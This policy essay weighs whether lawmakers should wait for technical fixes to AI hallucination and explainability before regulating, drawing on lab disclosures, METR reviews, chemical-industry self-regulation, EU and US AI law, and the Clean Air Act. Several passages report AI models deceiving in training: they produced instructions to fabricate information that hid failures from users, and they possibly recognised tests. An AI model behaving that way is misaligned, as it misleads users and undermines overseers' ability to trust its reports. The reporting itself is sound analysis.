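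In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI concentrates on AI that improves itself because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. But he adds that he doesn't necessarily think the field as a whole should greatly accelerate this research. A company in this position can believe that everyone should slow down and still have a reason not to slow down first.

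His main conclusion is that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Alignment means getting a model to try to do the right thing, and monitoring means checking what it is doing and why. Ten days later, OpenAI stated its own position on the whole industry in nearly the same words, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026).

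The statement is more relevant to explainability than to hallucination, because monitoring depends partly on understanding why a model acts as it does. It doesn't address hallucination, and OpenAI could hold this view while thinking that problem is nearly under control. Pachocki expects voluntary slowdowns and says OpenAI will hold back on its own when necessary, but he also wants governments or auditors to enforce "widely mandated safety bars". A request for regulation isn't always selfless, since large companies can benefit from rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet. Still, such a request from one of the industry's leaders makes it harder to argue that the industry needs no rules.

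Companies do sometimes put safety ahead of speed. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing down some training to improve safety. They did so after a series of incidents in which models had misbehaved.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including testing their models for dangerous abilities and reporting publicly on what the models can and can't do. Apple joined them in 2024. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

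Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the 16 companies had kept their commitments. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its model's limitations. They then looked for evidence in material each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest.

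The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 76.7%. Apple scored 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading developers, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

Every company reported its models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Fewer reported their models' limitations, and even OpenAI failed that indicator. A company selling a chatbot to a bank will readily explain what the chatbot can do, but the bank also needs to know which questions it gets wrong.

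The companies did worst at showing how they protect model weights, the numerical settings that a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but that can't be right. No company scored above 66.7%, so the other five could have raised the average to 20.8% at most.)

A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, since it may have done the work without publishing evidence. Companies can have good reasons to say little about security. The scores can also be too generous. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images because they don't make any. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

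The study is only indirect evidence about hallucination and explainability, because none of the eight commitments required companies to lower error rates or explain any output. It mainly shows how little the public could verify. Wang and colleagues partly blame the commitments, which were vague and created no way to monitor what companies did.

### Inspections by invitation

Anthropic has done more than make a general promise: it has published risk reports and let METR review them. These reviews mostly concern catastrophic risks, which matter less to the loan applicant than Rule 14. But they are a good test of voluntary disclosure, because Anthropic is relatively willing to disclose and METR is a competent reviewer.

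*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, but they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

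METR describes the review as relatively lightweight, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. To its credit, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on its limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

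Reviews like these can improve a company's work. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI-automated research. METR updated its review and expected Anthropic to change the public report as well. The terms of these reviews have also improved. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team and gave up any veto over their published risk analysis, according to a Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

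The public did not learn much more from this greater access. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. That may be a good reason, but outsiders still have to take METR's word. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and also found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

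A company can also change its own rules. Anthropic's safety policy used to commit it to slowing down or stopping if it could not give enough assurance about risk, whatever its competitors did. Version 3 dropped that commitment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an argument about this between Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, and Amodei. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and replied with a list of steps that had cost Anthropic money, including adopting strict safeguards against biological weapons, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and supporting a California AI safety law when regulation was unpopular.

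Mowshowitz accepts that these steps were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. The list is decent evidence that the company sincerely cares about safety. But it still dropped a promise, and people who had relied on that promise could do little except complain.

OpenAI created a new process for reporting misbehaviour by its models, though no industry standard required it to, and promptly disclosed six kinds of incident. In one, Slashdot reports, instances of GPT-5.6 Sol in training had produced instructions to invent information that would hide failures from the user. Customers could hardly have discovered this themselves. OpenAI deserves credit for telling them, but it can end the process whenever it likes.

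### What happened in the chemical industry

Other industries have tried self-regulation for long enough to measure the results. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Later that decade the main American chemical trade association introduced Responsible Care, a programme that required members to adopt environmental and safety codes but set no explicit penalties for failing to meet them.

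In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) used federal records to compare the toxic releases of members and non-members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, adjusting for each plant's size and products. They found no evidence that the programme had sped up its members' improvement, and members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

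A chemical company gains few customers by polluting less, because someone who buys a solvent doesn't breathe the fumes from the factory. AI companies have more reason to reduce hallucinations, because their customers have to deal with them. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, is therefore a better guide to AI harms that fall on outsiders, such as defamation, than to errors that annoy paying customers.

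The members are different too. In Wang and colleagues' study, the companies in the industry's safety group scored much higher than the rest, but the scores measured what companies disclosed, not how safe their models were. King and Lenox could measure actual pollution because a federal law required factories to report their toxic releases. AI companies don't have to report how often their chatbots mislead people. Cotra complains more generally that companies don't publish standardised safety claims that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute.

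### Bad explanations are harder to notice

A customer can often catch a hallucination eventually. Jake Moffatt found out about Air Canada's mistake when the airline refused to pay him, and someone who looks for Rule 14 in the lending code won't find it. The customer may never discover that an explanation is false. If the bank tells an applicant that it refused her because of her income, when the model mainly marked her down for her postcode, she has nothing to check that explanation against.

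In the earlier example, the bank lost an average of £20 for each wrong answer because one customer in ten complained and each complaint cost £200. If only one applicant in a hundred discovered that an explanation was false, and each complaint still cost £200, the average false explanation would cost the bank £2, and it would have almost no commercial reason to spend money on better explanations.

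Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a case in which people couldn't see what an algorithm had done to them. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union accused Facebook of letting employers show adverts for jobs such as roofing only to men. Its lawyer had trouble identifying people to bring the complaint, because a woman who never saw the advert had no way to know she had missed it.

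Katyal argued that companies should adopt codes of conduct and assess how their algorithms affect people, and that whistleblowers need better protection. But she turned to private measures largely because legislators were reluctant to act, and she did not reject regulation. Exposure by journalists can prompt a company to act, but it depends on them finding the problem first. In one of her examples, journalists revealed in 2016 that Facebook let advertisers exclude people by "ethnic affinity", and the company removed those categories from housing, credit and job adverts within about three months.

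Companies may even have reasons to explain less. OpenAI hid the full chain of thought when it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Pachocki says OpenAI mainly wanted to avoid pressure to make the reasoning look good, which could have made it less honest. He says it also wanted, secondarily, to stop rivals from training models on it. Both reasons make sense, but customers still got less of an explanation. Dun & Bradstreet likewise cited trade secrets when CK asked about her credit score.

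Pachocki also observes that current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. A developer can count a model's wrong answers on a quiz, train it to give fewer, and advertise the result. There is no comparable score for whether an explanation is true.

The third claim in the argument for waiting is that companies will build and deploy a fix unprompted. This is therefore fairly plausible for hallucinations that paying customers notice, but much less plausible for explainability. Amodei hopes interpretability will bring a commercial advantage in mortgages, but even that advantage depends on the law that requires lenders to explain their decisions.

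## Should lawmakers wait for technical fixes?

Lawmakers have good reason to wait before setting detailed technical standards for hallucination, because models are changing quickly and companies are already reducing the problem. They have much less reason to wait before requiring companies to explain their decisions, because a fix for explainability is further off and companies gain little by building one. The European Union and the US government both tried to delay or block AI rules in 2025 and 2026, but neither cited expected technical fixes as a reason.

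### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, made the best-known general case for waiting in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, and that a government should have to make a compelling case that something will cause serious harm before restricting it. He contrasted this with the precautionary principle, under which innovators must first show that their products are safe. He thought that a government preoccupied with worst-case outcomes would prevent many of the best outcomes. His favourite example was the internet, which flourished after American politicians in the 1990s decided not to require permission to launch online services.

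Thierer would still hold companies responsible, but he would have courts and consumer protection agencies do so after harm happens, using laws that apply to everyone. That approach works better for mistakes that customers discover, as Jake Moffatt did, than for false explanations, which people seldom notice.

### Rules for faults that disappear

Writing a rule can take years, and the rule may outlast the fault it was meant to address. Suppose that in 2023, when more than half of ChatGPT's references in one test were fake, a legislature had required a person to check every reference an AI model produced. If each check takes three minutes and 55% of references are fake, the checker finds a fake about every five and a half minutes. If only one reference in 1,000 is fake, finding one takes about 50 hours. This is a realistic danger, because the leading models now rarely invent references, and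 Queen and Zou found that many other well-known findings no longer held either.

However, a fault can vanish from the best models while remaining common in the ones people use. Courts and journals were still finding more invented references in 2026. Many rules also cost less to follow as the fault becomes rarer. A company that must correct false statements spends little in a month when nobody reports one, and a careful lawyer pays no penalty for filing invented citations. The risk that rules will become obsolete is a good reason not to require a fixed amount of work however often models are wrong, but a weak reason to reject rules that apply only when something goes wrong.

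### Choosing the wrong standard

An early rule may also measure the wrong thing. Suppose a law allowed banks to use only chatbots that answered at least 70% of the questions in Artificial Analysis's test correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 would pass with 79% and Gemini 4 Carbon would fail with at most 66%, even though Fable gives at least six times as many wrong answers. A law that capped wrong answers at 5% of questions would allow Gemini and ban Fable. A legislator who had never seen the two models compared might think either law sensible.

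Li, Yi and Chen (2026) warn in *Accuracy paradox* against making accuracy the only target of rules on hallucination, because an answer can also mislead people by oversimplifying. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue more broadly in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that "AI" covers such different technologies that any policy meant to govern all of it will fail.

One example of a disputed standard comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a company might be deceiving consumers if it distorted its model's outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), from the law firm ZwillGen, objected that the FTC had misunderstood how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means. In a comment for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Inserra, Huddleston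 and Londoño (2026) focused on what happens to innovation and free expression when federal regulators decide which models are accurate.

These critics show that accuracy is hard to define, but not that waiting makes it easier. The FTC published its draft more than three and a half years after ChatGPT came out. Lawmakers can avoid much of the problem by regulating a use, such as lending, and by requiring reasonable care instead of a particular score. The tribunal in Moffatt's case did not need a definition of AI or an official hallucination rate. Even Luccioni and LaCroix want governments to repurpose existing regulation.

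A law could set a workable standard for hallucination because a chatbot's error rate depends on how the company builds it. Some people think no standard could work, and *When Uncle Sam hallucinates* (Parent, 2024) compares regulating errors away to "trying to legislate the value of pi". That is a fair objection to a law that demands zero errors from a model that must answer everything. Parent also recommends giving government chatbots carefully vetted legal texts to work from, which a law could require.

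### Costs for small firms

Rules tend to cost small companies more in proportion to their size. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites one estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could make up as much as 17% of the total cost of an AI system, and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. To recover €400,000, a supplier with 1,000 customers could charge each of them €400, but a start-up with ten customers would have to charge each of them €40,000 and would probably lose them.

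Those are the upper ends of estimates made before the Act's main duties applied to anyone. Marino and Lane expect software to do much of the compliance work, which would make it cheaper, although the software they propose isn't finished. Small firms can also gain from regulation when they are buyers. A small lender can't afford to test a dozen chatbots, so it benefits if the law makes suppliers test them and publish the results.

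Lawmakers can reduce the burden on small suppliers without delaying a rule for everyone. The EU, for instance, has extended some of the Act's concessions for small businesses to somewhat larger ones. Lawmakers should be careful about exempting small suppliers completely, because an applicant given a false reason by a small lender is no better off than one given a false reason by a large bank.

### Slowing down the fix

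Regulation would be self-defeating if it delayed the fix. Paperwork leaves engineers less time for research, and a company that expects lawsuits may stop publishing its models' failures. A rule can also tie researchers to a method that turns out to be poor. In 2024, sparse autoencoders were the most fashionable interpretability tool. If a legislature had required developers to analyse every new model with them, Google DeepMind's team would have had to keep doing so after it found that simpler methods often worked better.

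On the other hand, a rule can create demand for a fix. American lenders must give the real reasons for refusing credit, so they have a reason to buy a credit model that is both accurate and readable. Deng and colleagues found that companies also build up their teams when they expect rules.

Neither side has much direct evidence. Hallucination rates fell after the EU passed its AI Act, but the Act's heaviest duties were not yet in force, so this doesn't show that such duties are harmless. The risk that regulation will slow progress is probably greater for hallucination, which companies are already working hard to reduce, than for explaining decisions to the people they affect. The risk is greatest when a law prescribes a method and smallest when it requires only a result that companies can already achieve.

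### People harmed in the meantime

A later fix does not help people who have already been harmed. Suppose a mortgage lender refuses 50,000 people a year and gives 2% of them a false reason. That is 1,000 people a year, so a two-year wait affects 2,000 people and an eight-year wait affects 8,000. Some of them could have corrected a mistake in their records and got the loan if they had known the real reason.

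Lawmakers should attribute to waiting only the part of this harm that a new rule would prevent and existing laws do not. Lenders in Europe and the United States must already give applicants reasons, so a new law that repeated the duty would help nobody. A more useful rule might require regular inspections of lenders, to catch false reasons that applicants would never discover, or testing of chatbots before launch.

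### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting can also make a problem harder to correct. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early twentieth-century British royal commission that thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time people understood the larger problems, they had built their towns around cars.

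Suppose the bank replaces its readable credit score with an opaque model and lets 40 experienced loan officers go. Five years later, a new law requires it to give applicants fuller reasons than its model can supply. The bank then has to build another model, renegotiate with its supplier and hire people who know how to judge an application. If the law had come first, the bank could have kept its old score.

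The dilemma is less serious for hallucination, because a bank can replace a bad chatbot in weeks or connect it to the lending code, which is much easier than rebuilding a town. But customers' habits may last longer than the software. If they get used to asking the chatbot and the bank closes its telephone line, they will have nowhere else to go when the chatbot is wrong.

Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to reverse and actively looking for mistakes. He did not conclude that governments should always regulate early, because part of his dilemma is that early rules go wrong when lawmakers know too little about the technology. His advice applies to rules as well as technologies, since a rule becomes harder to remove once companies have hired compliance staff and auditors have built a business on it.

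### A date that keeps moving

Anyone who wants lawmakers to wait should say for how long. Most of the deadlines for fixing hallucination that have already passed were missed, and missing one doesn't stop anyone from setting another. If a fix always seems to be two years away, waiting can look reasonable in 2026, 2028 and 2030, and a legislature can end up never acting without having decided not to.

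A lawmaker can guard against this by deciding in advance what would end the wait. For example, a legislature could agree to act in December 2028 unless independent tests show that the chatbots that banks use give wrong answers to fewer than one in 1,000 questions about the banks' own policies. The legislature would need someone to run those tests, so even a decision to wait may require a small rule that makes companies cooperate with the testing.

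### How much evidence is enough?

Researchers disagree about how much evidence lawmakers should have before they act. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025), an article in the journal *Science*, argues that AI policy should rest on credible evidence about what the technology does and which measures work. It recommends that governments help produce that evidence instead of simply waiting for it, through policies such as encouraging companies to test models before release, requiring them to disclose more about their safety practices, and protecting independent researchers who look for faults.

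*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) responds to earlier calls for evidence-based policy. It agrees that evidence is irreplaceable but argues that too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, because companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to release, and because some harms are much harder to measure than others. It also points out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. The paper lists 15 goals for rules that would help governments find and study AI risks.

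The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest, since both want governments to make companies disclose more. They differ mainly over what lawmakers should do while evidence is lacking. If a legislature treats the lack of evidence as a reason not to act, companies that publish little will face fewer rules than those that publish a lot.

Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument on explainability. Nobody knows how many loan applicants receive false reasons, because the applicants can't tell and lenders don't have to count them. Lawmakers who waited for that number before requiring inspections would not get it, because only inspections could provide it. Bommasani and colleagues' demand for evidence is easier to meet on hallucination, which public tests already measure in many ways. Lawmakers who ignored those tests could easily write an outdated rule, suited to the models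 of 2023.

The standard of evidence should also depend on what a rule costs. A requirement to report error rates costs little and produces evidence, so a reasonable suspicion of harm may be enough to justify it. A ban on using language models in lending would be expensive, so lawmakers should have good evidence that it would help more people than it hurt.

### What the choice depends on

A calculation with invented numbers can show when waiting is better than regulating now. Suppose a rule prevents 60 units of harm a year and costs 40 units a year, for a net gain of 20. A complete fix will arrive after either two years or eight, with equal probability. Once it arrives, the rule prevents nothing but still costs 40 a year until the legislature repeals it.

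Lawmakers can adopt the rule now, or they can wait two years and adopt it only if the fix hasn't arrived. The table shows the total net benefit of each choice.

| | Fix after two years | Fix after eight years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal takes one year: act now | 2 × 20 − 40 = 0 | 8 × 20 − 40 = 120 | +60 |
| Repeal takes one year: decide after two years | 0 | 6 × 20 − 40 = 80 | +40 |
| Repeal takes three years: act now | 2 × 20 − 120 = −80 | 8 × 20 − 120 = 40 | −20 |
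| Repeal takes three years: decide after two years | 0 | 6 × 20 − 120 = 0 | 0 |

Whether lawmakers should wait depends on how fast they can repeal a rule as well as on how fast engineers can fix the fault. With the same rule and the same technology, acting now is better if repeal takes one year, but waiting is better if it takes three.

Acting now gains two extra years of benefit, worth 40 units, whenever the fix arrives. Its disadvantage is that if the fix comes early, lawmakers are left with a useless rule that they would otherwise never have adopted. If the fix comes late, they have to repeal the rule either way, so the cost of repeal makes no difference to the choice. This gives a short formula:

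advantage of acting now = 40 × (1 − chance of an early fix × years needed for repeal)

If the chance of an early fix is 50% and repeal takes two years, acting now and waiting are equally good. If the chance is only 10%, as it might be for fully explaining a language model, acting now is 28 units better even when repeal takes three years. If the chance is 80%, as it might be for a chatbot that answers from a supplied document, waiting is 56 units better.

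The example favors waiting in one respect, because it assumes that lawmakers act after two years if the fix hasn't come. If they postpone the decision until year eight, they gain nothing, even in the case where repeal takes one year and deciding on time is worth 40. They also need to have the rule ready by year two. If they only start drafting it then and take two years to pass it, that 40 falls to 20. Lawmakers who prefer to wait should therefore write the rule while they wait.

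The example favors early action because it assumes that the rule doesn't slow the fix. Suppose the fault causes 100 units of harm a year without the rule and 40 with it. If the rule delays the fix by a year, people suffer another 40 units of harm and companies pay another 40 in costs, which cancels four years of the rule's net benefit.

Real fixes also tend to arrive gradually. If models improve a little each year, the harm that the rule prevents might fall from 60 to 50 and then to 35. At that point the rule's burden outweighs its benefit, and lawmakers should repeal it even though the fault is not completely fixed.

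How long repeal takes depends on the kind of rule. America's consumer finance regulator withdrew dozens of guidance documents in one day in 2025. A statute usually takes longer because a legislature has to vote again. The EU needed about eight months to postpone parts of its AI Act, even though few companies object to a postponement. Repealing a rule that has been in force for years could be harder, since some companies will have paid to comply and may like that new rivals have to pay too. Lawmakers can shorten the process by writing an expiry date into the rule.

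### Why the EU postponed its high-risk duties

The most important delay is to the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include the bank's loan model. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing them. The EU's Parliament and Council signed the final law on 8 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), it appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, less than a week before the original deadline.

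The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as lending, a delay of 16 months. For AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys, they apply from 2 August 2028. The Commission had wanted the duties to start when supporting standards were ready, with these dates as a final limit. The Parliament and Council chose fixed dates, which companies can plan around and which are harder to postpone unnoticed.

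The recitals, where EU legislators give their reasons for a law, attribute the postponement to administrative delays. According to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), technical standards, official guidance and the national authorities that would enforce the law were all late, so starting on time would have cost companies more than expected. The Council's announcement, which the EU's diplomatic service republished as EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, also stressed competitiveness and legal certainty.

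The legislators did not list an expected fix for hallucination or explainability among these reasons. They did say that standards provide "technical solutions", meaning agreed ways for companies to comply, such as how to test a system and what to record. A standard doesn't make a model more accurate. It is also much easier to predict when a committee will finish a standard than when researchers will make a discovery. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reported that several of the standards had been out for public consultation in the spring and others were close to final approval.

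The legislators also described poor accuracy and lack of transparency as risks "inherent to AI systems", so they probably did not expect engineers to remove these faults by December 2027.

The delay will have effects long after 2027, because most systems already on the market when the duties begin won't have to meet them. If a supplier first sells a loan model in November 2027, it can keep selling that model without meeting the requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030, but systems for private banks have no such deadline. The postponement gives suppliers 16 more months to put exempt systems on the market.

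This exemption also gives suppliers a reason to leave opaque models alone. A supplier that significantly redesigned its loan model to make it easier to explain would have to meet all the requirements, while one that left its model alone would not. Collingridge worried that old technology would be expensive to change, and the law adds to that expense.

The same EU law that delayed other rules bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Legislators evidently thought this harm was too serious for the ban to wait.

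### American efforts to block state laws

In the United States, the main dispute is whether the federal government should stop states from regulating AI, which lawyers call pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Republicans were trying again in November to pre-empt state AI laws.

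President Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025, he signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws.

Trump's main reason was that the United States was in a race with its adversaries and that "cumbersome regulation" would hold American companies back. He argued that 50 different sets of state rules would be hard to follow, especially for start-ups, and that some states were regulating beyond their borders. He also accused states of forcing ideological bias into models. According to the order, a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might make models produce false results.

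Trump did not suggest that companies would soon solve hallucination or explainability. When he said that the technology was in its "earliest days", he was arguing that America had to win a race. The order mentions accuracy only as something that state laws might damage. His concern about 50 sets of rules is a reason to have one national set rather than none, and he asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

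The FTC's draft policy statement of July 2026, which followed from this order, described Colorado's law as "impliedly preempted" where the law conflicts with federal regulation. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's summary, *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, wrong answers caused by real technical limits would not by themselves break the federal law against deceptive practices, but exaggerating how rarely a system makes mistakes might. A company that advertised a chatbot that "no longer hallucinates" could therefore be breaking that law. The FTC treated hallucination as a limitation that companies should be honest about, and did not base its position on a coming fix.

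By then, Colorado had already replaced its law. The new version, which the governor signed in May 2026, relies mainly on giving people notice. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. No court had yet ruled on the lawsuits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had filed against the original law. Federal pressure may have contributed to the change, but it had not legally forced Colorado to act.

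Other states kept regulating AI. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly doing so despite Trump's warnings. As of late November, the main federal attempts to override state laws were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which was a statute. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center says neither the president nor the FTC has the power to cancel state laws, though courts have yet to settle the matter.

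Congress is considering narrower limits on the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a proposal that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published in June. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft combined the three-year block on state laws with federal requirements for the most advanced models, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection. This differs from asking states to wait for a technical fix, because federal rules would have replaced some of theirs.

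Obernolte and Trahan followed it with the FRONTIER Act, which deals with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), a July summary from Trahan's office, explains that states could not impose new obligations on developers in the areas the bill covers. Broadband Breakfast lists those areas as risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill would not affect state laws that apply to everyone or rules for organisations that use AI, so a state could still make the bank explain its loan decisions or test its chatbot.

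Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and the bill is changing to suit them. On 19 November Trahan proposed turning the federal rules into a minimum, so that states could keep laws that protect people more. Someone would then have to decide which laws those are, which isn't always obvious. For example, if one state required chatbots to answer more questions correctly and another required them to give fewer wrong answers, both could claim to have the more protective law.

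## How can rules be written before a complete fix exists?

Governments can write rules before a technical solution exists. In 1970 the United States ordered carmakers to meet pollution limits that no existing technology could meet, and drug regulators approve medicines that nobody fully understands. Both approaches can work for hallucination because inspectors can count wrong answers. Explainability is harder to regulate because an explanation can satisfy everyone who reads it and still be false.

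### Forcing cleaner cars

The Clean Air Act of 1970 is probably the most famous technology-forcing law in American history, according to Johnson's *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (2016). The law required carmakers to cut emissions from new cars by 90% and let them choose how. *Milestones*, a timeline from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the deadlines as 1975 for hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) and carbon monoxide, and 1976 for nitrogen oxides. While the Senate was considering the bill, the head of the federal air pollution agency asked for "a reasonable time" to comply, since some of the necessary devices didn't exist. Senator Thomas Eagleton replied, "I am trying to force the state of the art," according to the Congressional Record.

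Carmakers did have a rudimentary catalytic converter to build on. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* recounts that Eugene Houdry had invented the device, which turns exhaust gases into less harmful ones, by the late 1950s. Carmakers didn't install it, and the government later accused them of conspiring to keep such technology off the market. In 1969, the year before the Act, Chrysler's director of emission control gave a paper called "We've done the job—What's Next?" He put the cost of developing technology for further cuts in emissions at $10 billion.

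The Act also let the EPA postpone the 1975 limits by one year if carmakers had tried in good faith to meet them, the technology wasn't available, and the delay was essential to the public interest. A study by the National Academy of Sciences also had to support the conclusion about the technology. The EPA refused the carmakers' first requests in May 1972. They went to court, and the judges told the agency to reconsider because wrongly refusing a delay could do more damage than wrongly granting one.

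In April 1973 the EPA granted carmakers the extra year but set interim limits for it. It made the limits stricter in California, so that every new car sold there would need a catalytic converter (Senate Committee on Public Works, *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency*, 1973). Californians bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, so carmakers could learn to mass-produce converters without risking their whole output.

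| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with no controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| 1974 limit | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| 1975 interim limit | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1975 interim limit, California | 0.9 | 9 | 2.0 |
| Congress's original target | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

The interim limits matter most for the argument about waiting for a complete fix. Congress wanted hydrocarbons to fall by 8.29 grams from the level of an uncontrolled car, and the 1975 limit achieved 87% of that cut, or 7.2 grams. Carmakers missed Congress's target, but their 1975 models were still much cleaner than uncontrolled cars.

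The car industry's forecasts were also too pessimistic. In 1973 General Motors said that fitting catalytic converters to its 1975 models was out of the question. By March 1975 it had them in 85% of its cars, according to a *Science* article reprinted in Congressional Record's *Clean Air Act* (1975). The converters also saved fuel, because engineers could tune the engine for efficiency and let the converter clean up the exhaust. AI executives have been too optimistic about when they will end hallucination, but a deadline would give them a reason to be too pessimistic.

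The last part of the cut was much harder. A White House memorandum from the Energy Resources Council (1975) estimated that meeting the full targets would make a car about $350 more expensive than a 1974 model, while keeping the 1975 limits would add $95. Cars that met the full targets would also burn 7% to 17% more fuel. Converters also turned some of the sulfur in petrol into sulfuric acid. The White House asked Congress to freeze the limits until 1981.

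Carmakers had already won three postponements by then. In 1977 Congress moved the deadlines to 1980 and 1981 and kept the nitrogen oxide target only as a research objective, as Resources for the Future's *Clean Air Amendments of 1977* explains. According to the EPA, new cars first met the amended standards in 1981, most of them with a converter that treated all three pollutants at once. The limit for nitrogen oxides didn't fall below Congress's original 0.4 grams until 2001, 25 years after the original deadline.

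So the law worked, but late and at a cost. The EPA says some of its air pollution programmes have cost less than it first estimated, partly because nobody can predict what engineers will invent. The EPA isn't a neutral judge of its own rules, but General Motors' experience with converters supports its claim.

The safety valve also produced technical knowledge. A legal settlement barred carmakers from sharing research on emissions, so outsiders knew little about what was possible. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how both regulators and the industry itself learned from the EPA's hearings on whether to grant a delay. An AI law could produce similar knowledge by requiring any company that wants more time to show what it has tried and how well it worked.

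A lawmaker could copy most of this for hallucination. For example, a law could limit a bank's chatbot to 10 wrong answers per 1,000 questions about the bank's own policies next year and one per 1,000 in 2030, with a one-year delay for companies that prove they need it. The same approach would fail if the law required a full account of a language model's computation, because nobody has a way to measure how much of a model's reasoning an explanation captures, whereas the EPA could measure grams per mile at the exhaust pipe.

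### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. They use both because patients get better. Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that people should judge medical AI the same way, by testing its accuracy rather than requiring explanations for its outputs.

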